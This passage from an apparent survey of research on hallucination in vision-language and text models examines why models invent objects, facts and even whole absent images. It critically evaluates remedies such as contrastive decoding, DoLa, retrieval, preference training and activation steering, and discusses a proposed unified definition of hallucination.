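Some questions require a model both to read an image and to recall facts. One FACTS example pairs an image of an orange locomotive with the question "What is this and what year was it introduced?" The published answer identifies it as number 2203 of the Sonora-Baja California railway, introduced in 1949. The model identified the locomotive correctly but dated its model line to 1939 and its construction to 1945. The judge gave the response credit for one of the two essential facts and recorded a contradiction.

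The photograph shows the number 2203 on the front of the train but not the year. If the reference is right, the false date is a factual fabrication, even though the question came with an image. "Introduced" is also ambiguous, since a model line can date from 1939 even if one engine entered service ten years later. To find the cause of the error, a researcher would have to name the locomotive in text and ask for the year again. If the answer was still wrong, the model either lacked the fact or could not recall it. A correct answer would show that the model could recall the fact from the name but had not done so from the picture.

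Most models recall fewer facts from correctly identified pictures than from names. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this is because a model must first work out what the picture shows and then retrieve a fact about it, and that some models finish the first step too late.

When a prompt names the Perito Moreno Glacier in text, the name is available from the first layer. Early feed-forward layers can add stored facts about the glacier, and later layers pass "Argentina" to the end of the prompt. With a picture, the model starts from image vectors that don't resemble any name. If it identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, the early layers that would have supplied the country have already run, and the model can't return to them within the same step.

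The researchers looked for the layers involved with attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. They ran the model normally and then with noise added to the name or the image, and estimated each component's effect as

effect ≈ |g · (h(normal) − h(noisy))|,

where h is the component's output and g measures how strongly the difference between the two runs' predictions depends on that output. In the text models, recall relied on early layers at the position of the name and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. Three LLaVA-type models that received pictures used only the second group. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or nothing when they receive a picture, used both.

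To test whether late recognition of the pictured subject causes these errors, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions for each LLaVA-type model that its original text model answered correctly and the vision-language version did not. They copied the early feed-forward outputs from the text run into the picture run. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. However, the text run contained the subject's name, so the copied outputs could carry both the subject's identity and facts about it. The result shows that later layers could use this information, but it does not establish that late recognition caused the errors.

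They also trained probes to classify pictures into 50 ordinary categories. In the LLaVA-type models, the probes did poorly on early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well throughout. But the probes used the internal states at the words of the question, so a low score in an early layer may mean only that the information had not yet moved there from the image.

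The two-step account also predicts that a model should do better if it first writes down the name of what is in the image, because the name then passes through all the layers as text. Most models did do better when they wrote the name first.

| Model | From a picture, before → after | From a name, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36% → 48% | 41% → 45% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% → 71% | 68% → 72% |
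| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% → 37% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 73% → 79% | 77% → 79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% → 18% | 30% → 35% |

In the first four models, writing out the reasoning helped much more with pictures than with names. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse with pictures, possibly because its answers were less orderly. The pattern fits the account well, although extra text could also help in other ways, such as by letting a model check its first impression.

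"Too late" is probably a matter of degree. Hochman and colleagues found that text models can often retrieve the same fact through more than one set of layers, which may be why LLaVA models still answer some of these questions correctly. The account covers only facts that a model can recall when it reads the name, so it does not explain why models invent forks or make up birthdays they never learned. It describes a third kind of failure, in which the model correctly identifies what is in the image and has learned the fact but does not connect the two.

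### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models also describe images they have not been given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions that each referred to an image, but attached no images. Gemini 3 Pro gave a licence plate number as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as 98. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed features of the missing slide.

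On average, the commercial models, which also included Claude Opus 4.5, answered in this way more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The count includes every response in which a second model found neither uncertainty nor a mention of the missing image, so it may include a few that described nothing visual. The researchers tested the models through developer interfaces. In the ordinary chat products, models noticed the missing image more often, unless the prompt said there was an attachment.

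Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. Four commercial models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Chance accounts for some of this, because most of the questions offer a choice of answers. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random. But a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, did better on new questions from the same collection than the commercial models and the radiologists who had the X-rays. The wording of the questions must also have contained many clues to the answers.

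Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was more accurate when they did not mention that the images were missing than when they told it to guess without them. On one benchmark, this was true in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that a model that assumes an image is present works in a different mode and uses cues that it ignores when guessing. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and the study did not examine internal states, so separate modes are a hypothesis.

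They distinguish these "mirages", in which a model invents the input its whole answer depends on, from hallucinations, in which it adds a false detail to a real task. A mirage can still lead to the right answer.

The invented plate number is a perceptual error in content, because it is a claim about what an image shows, but its cause is closer to that of factual fabrication. No image vectors reached the language model, so it produced the number from the text and its training alone. The error therefore could not have come from an encoder misreading the image or from the language model's prior overriding visual evidence.

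The birthday question is an imperfect parallel, because a real person has a birthday and the plate never existed. A question about something invented, such as which sport the fictitious Michael Batkin plays, is closer. Both it and the plate question assume something false, and the right response is to point that out. GPT-5.5's 23% error rate on unanswerable questions about software logs may reflect the same failure in a task with no images.

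It is harder to establish whether a model does this when it receives an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model objected when the image was missing. They rephrased questions to find pairs with the same image but different labels. They then trained probes on the internal states of Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model while the image was present.

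On radiology questions, ordinary linear probes identified the mirage-like answers 75% and 72% of the time. Probes that used the difference between the two states in a pair reached 97% and 96%, but comparing two matched examples is easier than judging one. Scores were generally lower on benchmarks whose questions gave more away. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text without using any visual representation. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that.

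The second kind would be a real link between the two errors, since the model would be fabricating something like a percept. The evidence for it is indirect, and the researchers leave a causal test to future work. An answer can stay the same without the image simply because the image matches what the model would predict from the text alone. The labels also depend on how the model responds to each wording, so the probes may partly detect phrasing that triggers an objection. The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder, but an encoder that receives only the image produces the same output for both members of a pair, so it could not have carried the signal.

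Newer open models still differ widely in whether they refuse to answer questions about a missing image, and the same model may refuse one kind of question but make up answers to another. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four models 1,300 questions about views of a scene without giving them the images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about whether views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

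## Do the same remedies work for both?

A method aimed at one cause of error should fail where that cause is absent, so a method that removed both invented objects and invented facts would strengthen the case for a common cause. The shared effect could be superficial, though, because anything that makes a model answer "no" or "I don't know" more often will reduce both errors. It will also replace some right answers.

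Researchers have tested most of these methods on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Much of the evidence on images comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and may not apply to the commercial systems of late 2026.

### Subtracting the language prior

Visual contrastive decoding changes how software chooses each word but leaves the model's weights alone. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model twice at every step, once with the real image and once with a copy distorted by random noise. If z is a logit and a is the strength of the contrast, the new score of a word w is

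score(w) = (1 + a) · z_clean(w) − a · z_distorted(w).

Adding noise to an image should leave the model with little to rely on except its language prior. As Leng and colleagues added more noise to a picture of a black banana, the model increasingly favoured "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the noisy run's scores should therefore remove some of the prior's influence.

Suppose a photograph shows a spoon but no fork, and a is 1, the default.

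| Word | Logit, clean image | Logit, distorted image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| spoon | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

"Fork" leads in the ordinary run, but "spoon" wins after the subtraction because its score depends more on the image. The method backfires if something in the picture suggested the fork, such as a blurred strip of metal, because noise would then lower the score of "fork" as well. If the logit for "fork" with the distorted image were 0.8, its new score would be 3.2, and its lead over "spoon" would grow from 0.2 to 0.6. Such cases may be common, since Wang and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the invented objects in LLaVA's captions to ambiguous regions of the image.

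Leng and colleagues also added a plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose probability in the ordinary run is less than a tenth of the top word's, so that the subtraction can't favor implausible words. They report F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE across three early open models.

### Where the gains on POPE come from

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these gains are unrelated to reducing hallucination. They trace part of them to the plausibility constraint. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Leng and colleagues' baseline picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it would answer "yes" about once in eleven attempts. The constraint sets a threshold of 9.1%, which rules out "yes". Greedy decoding, which always takes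 the most probable word, gives the same answer without a second run.

To remove this advantage, Yin and colleagues used greedy decoding as the baseline. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the published figures also show how often the model invented one. If y is the share of "yes" answers, then

"yes" to absent objects = y − accuracy + 1/2.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy → contrastive | COCO, random questions | GQA, adversarial questions |
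|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% → 88.6% | 80.9% → 78.0% |
| "Yes" to present objects (derived) | 76.3% → 85.0% | 84.9% → 91.3% |
| "Yes" to absent objects (derived) | 2.1% → 7.8% | 23.1% → 35.3% |

The method made the model answer "yes" more often on both image sets, COCO and GQA. On COCO, the model had been answering "yes" too rarely, so its accuracy rose even though it invented objects nearly four times as often. On GQA, it already answered "yes" too often, and its accuracy fell.

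The shift comes from the noisy run, in which the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions. Subtracting that run's scores therefore mostly subtracts a preference for "no". Yin and colleagues got comparable gains on POPE by adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the shift for individual questions. Among questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "yes", the method raised "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 3.3 logits when the object was absent and 3.6 when it was present. It pushed 96.5% of the false answers further in the wrong direction. Shifting every question by the same constant gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods in the study. The researchers chose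 the best constant using the same questions, which inflates its accuracy, but the constant contains no information about any picture.

A shift towards "yes" cannot help with captions, and the method did worse on them than greedy decoding. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that named an absent object rose from 49.8% with greedy decoding to 58.6% with the method, while the share of real objects mentioned rose only from 80.6% to 82.1%. Bendre and colleagues found that greedy decoding also did better on captions with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions named an absent object, compared with 57.2% for the real method.

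The method has other drawbacks. *ClearSight* (2025) points out that the second run makes the model much slower, and that subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent, since that prior also helps hold sentences together.

A different comparison run can give better results. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 2,000 questions, each with five objects to choose from, and checked whether each method raised the scores of real objects relative to invented ones. The original method, which adds noise to the image, did so on 41.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, a later method that instead alters the visual representations inside the model, did so on 98.3%, and accuracy rose to 83.1%.

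On POPE, AvisC raised the share of "yes" answers about present objects from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share about absent ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A general shift towards "yes" would have raised both shares, so AvisC seems to help the model tell present objects from absent ones, if only slightly. The larger gain on the five-option questions is harder to interpret because the baseline sampled its answers, which would give an advantage to any method that made the model's choices less random. Ren and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8.4 points on POPE for NoLan, which subtracts the output of a run with no image, but they follow Leng and colleagues' setup, so NoLan needs the same comparison with greedy decoding.

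### Contrasting layers in text models

Contrastive decoding began in text models, where it subtracts the scores of a smaller, weaker model. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, tested this version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, one of Meta's first open models, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%. But the share of informative answers fell from 69.0% to 45.0%, and the model declined to answer 62.7% of the questions, up from 38.1%. Contrastive decoding similarly improved a vision-language model's headline score while making it say "yes" more often.

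Chuang and colleagues' own method, DoLa, needs only one model and contrasts its final layer with an earlier one. They apply the logit lens to an early layer and score each word by

score(w) = log q_final(w) − log q_early(w),

where q is the probability at each layer. At every step, the software picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. A plausibility constraint again removes unlikely words.

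Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. An early layer gives Seattle a probability of 40% and Olympia, the right answer, 5%. The final layer gives Seattle 40% and Olympia 30%, so the model would ordinarily answer "Seattle". DoLa gives Seattle a score of log(0.40/0.40) = 0 and Olympia a score of log(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8, so it picks Olympia. The method assumes that early layers supply plausible-sounding words and later layers add the facts.

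DoLa and visual contrastive decoding both use subtraction, which can only rerank candidates using information the model already has. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, the two layers that DoLa compares might both give every date a probability of 1/365, and every date would then score log 1 = 0. If the layers happen to differ, DoLa will favour some date for no good reason. Similarly, when the image encoder has failed to capture a small spoon, neither the clean run nor the noisy run in visual contrastive decoding contains it.

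DoLa raised the LLaMA family's TruthfulQA scores by 12 to 17 percentage points, but Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, could not extend this result to most other models. They tested ten models from seven families. On the single-answer version of the test, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. Accuracy did not change for five models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.

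They also found that part of the original gain came from the scoring, because Chuang and colleagues had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. Correcting this reduced DoLa's result from 64% to 52% on a measure of how much weight LLaMA put on the right options. Without DoLa, the result was 41%. To explain why the method fails elsewhere, Da Silva and colleagues observed that the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so a contrast with earlier layers boosts both.

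*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) also found no benefit. On 200 TruthfulQA questions with Llama 3 8B, the best of seven DoLa settings scored 60%, compared with 61% for greedy decoding.

Several groups have applied DoLa to captions, with inconsistent results.

| Source | Model | Captions with an absent object, before → after |
|---|---|---|
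| *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 47.6% |
| *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* | InstructBLIP | 54.2% → 66.2% |
| *Rethinking Visual Neglect* | LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% → 74.4% |
| *Rethinking Visual Neglect* | Shikra | 61.0% → 50.6% |

*When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) and *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) report opposite effects of DoLa on invented objects in LLaVA-1.5, so the effect probably depends on settings such as the choice of layers. The improvement in Shikra is doubtful because the study's measure of repetition rose from 0.4 to 285.7, and a repetitive caption has less room for new objects. DoLa doesn't reliably reduce either invented objects or invented facts, so its failure to transfer to vision-language models is poor evidence that the two errors have different causes.

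### Supplying the missing evidence

Retrieval, unlike subtraction, can give a text model facts it doesn't know. The system searches for a relevant document and adds it to the prompt, so the model no longer has to answer from memory. Haas and colleagues report that models with a search tool score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. But retrieval doesn't make a model less likely to invent a birthday when the search finds nothing. It also turns a question of factuality into one of faithfulness to the document, which the model can still misread or contradict.

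A captioning model already has the photograph as evidence, so the nearest equivalent is a better view of it, such as a crop or a zoom. *HALC* (2024) uses an object detector to choose which part of the image to examine, then contrasts the model's predictions for different views. With MiniGPT-4, accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 61.3% on POPE's random questions and from 55.3% to 55.7% on its popular ones. A closer look does little to help here because the model's main problem was saying "yes" too often. Its precision and recall imply that it said "yes" to about three-quarters of the randomly chosen absent objects.

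A closer view should help mainly where poor visibility is the problem. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, making the important object clearer helped with blurred images but not with clean ones.

*Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies retrieval to images. The method fetches a reference picture of each object under consideration and uses the model's scores for those pictures to adjust its scores for the original image. A reference picture of a fork shows what forks look like, which may help with an ambiguous patch. A retrieved document can give someone's birthday, but a reference picture gives no evidence of whether there was a fork on the user's table, which only the user's photograph shows.

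Both remedies could help with questions about facts that a picture doesn't show, such as the year a pictured locomotive entered service. The system has to read the locomotive's number before it can search for the date. A sharper crop helps it read the number, and retrieval helps it find the date. If the model misreads the number, the search may return an accurate document about the wrong locomotive.

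### Training models to prefer accurate answers

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely than the worse one. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, found a way to build such pairs without human labels. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5 would mention a potted plant in a long description of a room, then answer "no" when asked whether the picture contained one.

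Their method uses this inconsistency. The model writes several descriptions of an image, and the system splits each one into claims and turns these into yes-or-no questions. The same model answers the questions, and descriptions with fewer contradictions become the preferred examples. The researchers checked a sample of the short answers by hand. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no", it was right 94% of the time about objects, 80% about attributes and 77% about relations.

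After this training, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, and its F1 on AMBER's short questions rose from 74.7% to 85.2%. Shorter descriptions can lower the hallucination rate, but they could not have caused the rise in F1. Han and colleagues also report better results on two general tests of usefulness. The improvement is much larger than that from contrastive decoding, and it suggests that the model often had the right visual information but did not use it when writing at length.

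All of Han and colleagues' tests involve images. The method should also work for facts that a model has stored but fails to recall, since a short question might elicit the right answer when a request for a long biography does not. It is less useful for facts the model never learned. A model that has invented a birthday of 3 July may also agree when asked whether the person was born on 3 July, and the training would then reward a consistent falsehood.

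Developers can also train a model to abstain. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, with almost as many right ones. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training.

A captioning model abstains by leaving out objects it is unsure of. Han and colleagues describe an existing method, Less Is More, that limits responses to objects the model is highly confident about. Users can see when a text model declines to give someone's birthday, but they can't tell from a caption alone that it has left out a real spoon.

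### Side effects on reasoning about images

Training against hallucination does not necessarily improve other kinds of visual understanding. Hoang and Hasan (2026) asked models to write chains of cause and effect for 500 photographs in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*. For a windy beach scene, a good chain would be that the wind pushes on the umbrellas and they topple. LLaVA-RLHF, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to hallucinate less, scored 0.8 and 1.3 out of 10 on the two levels of difficulty. LLaVA-NeXT, a related model of the same size, scored 7.8 and 7.6.

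LLaVA-RLHF left 76.4% of its responses blank, so its low scores may reflect a failure to respond as much as poor reasoning. Hoang and Hasan suspect that its training taught it to suppress output when the format is unfamiliar. But they compared different models rather than one model before and after training, so they have not shown that the training caused the problem. The weakness isn't universal, since Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.5 on the same task.

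Their reverse experiment is better controlled. They trained Qwen-VL-Chat on 45,000 examples, most of them with causal chains, and its chain scores rose from 3.8 to 5.7 and from 4.3 to 6.5. Its accuracy on POPE barely changed, from 83% to 82%, though its hallucination rate on another test, MMHal-Bench, fell from 48% to 43%. At least in this model, causal reasoning improved a good deal while object detection stayed about the same. Four other models had equally stable POPE scores, but three of them improved little or not at all on the chains, so they add little to the argument.

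### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning has improved text models' factual accuracy more consistently than contrastive methods have. In Sun's tests on Llama 3 8B, asking the model to reason first raised accuracy on 500 trivia questions from 75.6% to 81.2% and the score on 200 TruthfulQA questions from 61% to 73%.

The benefit of having a model criticise and revise its answer was less certain. On the full TruthfulQA set, revised answers scored 3.1 percentage points higher than the originals with one judge model, but 3.9 points lower when GPT-6 Astra judged the same answers. Sun could not have the reasoning answers on TruthfulQA judged again, so the 12-point gain from reasoning depends on a single judge. The trivia result is better evidence for the benefit of reasoning, and it fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts.

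Venhoff and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning also helps most models recall facts about what a picture shows. There is less evidence that it helps them detect objects. In Hoang and Hasan's results, LLaVA-CoT, an open model trained to reason step by step, had a hallucination rate of 41% on MMHal-Bench, compared with 51% for LLaVA-NeXT, but it did no better on POPE (85% against 86%). Because these are different models, the gap on MMHal-Bench may have nothing to do with reasoning.

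Extra text can also lead a model to mention more invented objects. Chen and colleagues had a model continue captions from a neutral opening or from one that had more adjectives and other detail but named no additional objects. The richer opening raised the share of continuations that named an object not in the image from 20.0% to 31.7%, although the continuations were equally long. Among all the objects named, the share not in the image barely changed, at 23.7% and 24.1%, so the model apparently named more objects at about the same error rate. A chain of reasoning that describes the scene in detail could have the same effect.

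### Steering internal states

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal states while it writes. Inference-time intervention, a well-known version for text, identifies attention heads that respond differently to true and false answers and shifts their outputs in the "true" direction. According to Sun, the original work raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early assistant model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. In Sun's own test on Llama 3 8B, the best setting scored 56% on 100 questions, compared with 58% for greedy decoding. As with DoLa, the large gains were on early models.

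In *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024), 48.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions named an absent object under inference-time intervention, compared with 57.0% under DoLa. Guo and colleagues measured 49.8% for the unmodified model, so any improvement from inference-time intervention was probably small, although the two setups may differ.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed specifically for images. The researchers found a "truthfulness" direction in LLaVA-1.5 by giving it the same picture and question with either a right or a wrong answer attached. They found a "perception" direction by comparing clean images and correct object lists with noisy images and false lists. The two directions mostly involved different attention heads, with the largest differences in neighbouring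 layers near the end of the network. Both sets of examples were about pictures, and neither tested facts recalled from memory, so the result does not show that telling the truth and seeing are separate abilities.

Adding both vectors raised LLaVA-1.5's score on four sets of questions about objects, counts, positions and colours from 565 to 660 out of 800. On POPE, its accuracy with COCO photographs rose from 81.4% to 86.8%. The published precision and recall indicate that it missed fewer real objects but said "yes" to more absent ones, about 13% instead of 10%. In Qwen-VL, that share rose from about 5% to 12%. LLaVA's 81.4% baseline also looks low, because Guo and colleagues averaged 86.9% using greedy decoding with the same model and types of question.

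Steering can greatly reduce invented objects in captions, but it sometimes removes useful detail too. VISTA, another steering method in Guo and colleagues' comparison, lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.8% to 19.2%. The captions also became 15% shorter and mentioned 62.6% of the real objects, down from 80.6%. In mPLUG-Owl2, another open model, VISTA raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 57.8% to 69.8%.

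Reducing invented objects doesn't always make captions less detailed. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* reports a steering method that reduced invented objects in four models without lowering F1, which would have fallen if the captions had left out many more real objects. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues suppressed the "hallucination pathway", models missed at least one additional real object for every invented object that the change prevented.

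### Which remedies carry over?

Few of these studies test the same remedy on both kinds of error. In the table, "not tested" refers only to the study named in the cell.

| Remedy | Effect on invented objects | Effect on invented facts | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | More inventions than greedy decoding with the original method; small gain on POPE with AvisC | More truthful answers in early LLaMA models, but many more refusals | Both versions change how readily the model says "yes" or declines |
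| DoLa | Inconsistent, even within one model | Clear gains in early LLaMA models, little or none in most others | Tests on images show no reliable benefit |
| Retrieval, or a closer view | Almost no change on POPE with *HALC* | Nearly perfect short answers with a search tool | Weak parallel: a search adds a fact, while a crop shows the same evidence more clearly |
| Preference training | AMBER hallucination rate down from 36.4% to 10.3% | Not tested by Han and colleagues | None from this study; plausible for stored facts |
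| Abstention | Less Is More keeps only objects the model is confident about | Far fewer errors in a newer OpenAI model that declines more often | No matched test in these studies |
| Longer reasoning | No clear gain in detecting objects | Trivia accuracy up from 75.6% to 81.2% | Also helps models recall facts about what a picture shows |
| Activation steering | Large reductions in some models, sometimes with a loss of detail | Large gain in Alpaca, none in Llama 3 8B | Inference-time intervention runs on both, with little sign of benefit in captions |

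## Does one concept of hallucination cover both errors?

Computer vision researchers used the word "hallucination" before language researchers did, and they used it for a desirable result. From the late 1990s, face hallucination meant sharpening a small, blurred picture of a face by adding plausible detail. The word came to mean an error when systems began to write sentences. Rohrbach and colleagues applied it to captions in 2018, at about the time it was spreading in research on translation. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions by field. An entry from 2017 describes translations that are fluent but unrelated to the input, and several from 2020 describe summaries and answers that the source document doesn't support.

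All of these definitions compare an output with an input, so the invented fork and the bad translation began as the same kind of error. As models came to answer more questions from memory, researchers extended "hallucination" to claims that are false about the world, such as the invented birthday. Some treated general knowledge as another "source" to which an output could be unfaithful.

The older vocabulary does not cover both errors well. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides translation errors into intrinsic hallucinations, which misstate something in the source, and extrinsic ones, which add content without regard to it. Calling a steel knife wooden is intrinsic, while adding that the kitchen is in Lyon is extrinsic, even if it is true. A birthday question has no source, so neither label fits a wrong answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations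 Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, nevertheless call such errors extrinsic, meaning factually wrong. "Extrinsic" can therefore mean a true but unsupported detail in one paper and a falsehood in another.

### A definition meant to cover every case

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling a claim a hallucination always means comparing it with some standard of truth, which researchers often leave unstated. For example, a prompt might say that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, it contradicts the prompt but is right about the world. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this reply a hallucination, while one who studies factual questions might not.

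The proposed definition makes the standard explicit. The reference world, W, is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. Formally, it consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier dialogue) and rules about which combinations can occur. The view, V, is the part of that world available to the model for a given input x. The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree. Together they determine a truth function, T(x, c), which labels each claim c as true, false or unknown. If C(y) is the set of claims that a user can observe in the output y, then

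y is a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

Liu and colleagues use a summary, a question about a Nobel Prize, a retrieval system and a web agent as examples. None of these involves a picture, but their definition extends easily to the kitchen caption. Their treatment of the Nobel question also applies to the birthday example.

| | Kitchen caption | Birthday question |
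|---|---|---|
| Input, x | The photograph and a request to describe it | A request for Kalai's birthday, with no source |
| Reference world, W | What the photograph shows | The facts of Kalai's life |
| View, V | The whole photograph | Nothing |
| Conflict policy, P | The photograph overrides what kitchens usually contain | The facts override the model's memory |
| Claims, C(y) | There is a plate; there is a knife; there is a fork | The birthday is 3 July |
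| Labels from T | True; true; false | False |

A single false claim makes an output a hallucination, so both outputs are hallucinations. The reply "I don't know" makes no claim about the date, and a caption that leaves out the knife makes no claim about the knife, so neither is a hallucination.

The photograph neither confirms nor rules out "a kitchen in Lyon", so T returns "unknown" and the phrase is not a hallucination, although Mickus and colleagues' annotators would have marked it as one. Liu and colleagues say their definition subsumes the earlier ones, but it reproduces this earlier usage only if a researcher stipulates that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. The correct but unsupported election date in Maynez and colleagues' example would then count as "false". Liu and colleagues accept the general consequence that their definition measures consistency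 with a specified reference, not absolute truth.

### What the definition is good for

The main benefit Liu and colleagues claim for their definition is that it makes researchers state their assumptions, and CHAIR shows why this would help. Its object list omits plates, which is a fault in W. It also treats "a bench for people to sit on" as a claim that people are present, which is a fault in C(y) and needs a different repair. Liu and colleagues also ask researchers to preserve hedges when they extract claims. Their definition excludes "likely a fork" but covers "70% likely to be a fork", which someone could test.

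A fully specified world also removes the need for human judges. In chess, a program can set up a position in which a pawn blocks White's path to the black queen. If a model claims that White can take the queen in one move, the program can label the claim false from the rules alone. On HalluWorld, the benchmark built on this idea, error rates varied widely between kinds of question.

The definition is also said to sort remedies by what they change. A search tool changes V, abstention training changes how readily a model makes a claim, and better training improves the model's internal approximation of W. This helps explain why retrieval suits the birthday question better than the caption, but V is too coarse to explain much more. If the encoder fails to capture a small spoon, the spoon is still part of the view under the definition, which has no term to distinguish this case from one in which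 the encoder captures the spoon and the language model ignores it.

Liu and colleagues also answer three rival views. One, held by some researchers, is that hallucination is mainly a problem of calibration, meaning that models answer when they should express doubt. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of a web agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would avoid a false claim by saying it was unsure how to proceed, but it would still fail the task. The example shows that calibration isn't enough to make an agent competent, but not that a calibrated agent can still hallucinate, because under their own definition an agent that makes no false claim doesn't hallucinate.

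Some researchers expect retrieval to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues reply that models can misread what they retrieve, and that some questions need inference, such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled. Others think each field needs its own engineering and no shared definition. Liu and colleagues answer that only a shared framework explains why retrieval helps so much with factual questions and so little with running code, where the reference world is the state of the program. But this reply also supports the rival view. If a remedy works only for certain choices of W and V, an engineer who knows only that an error is a hallucination can't tell which remedy to use.

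### A false claim or a wrong internal model?

The formal definition depends only on the output. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, only for errors in a model's internal picture of the world. They separate these from planning errors, in which the picture is right but the action is poor, and from incentive errors, in which a model "may know it is uncertain" but its training or the prompt leads it to sound confident. A model that holds the right information and still outputs a false claim therefore hallucinates under the formal definition but not under the narrower one.

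Both text and vision-language models can give wrong answers even when they seem to have the correct information. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered "Arctic fox" under one prompt, although it normally named the right animal. In Li and colleagues' patched photographs, probes detected missing objects more reliably than the models' own answers did. LLaVA-1.5 described a potted plant but answered no when asked whether there was one.

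Whether these models had a wrong internal picture depends on what counts as their internal picture. If it includes whatever a probe or another prompt can bring out, then "Arctic fox" came from a model with the right picture and is not a hallucination. But a probe may find information that never reaches the part of the model that produces the answer. If the internal picture is instead whatever produced the answer, every false claim comes from a wrong picture, and the restriction excludes no false claims.

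The birthday example fits the narrow reading even less well. If DeepSeek-V3 had stored no date, it had no incorrect belief about the birthday, so the narrow reading would exclude a standard example of factual fabrication.

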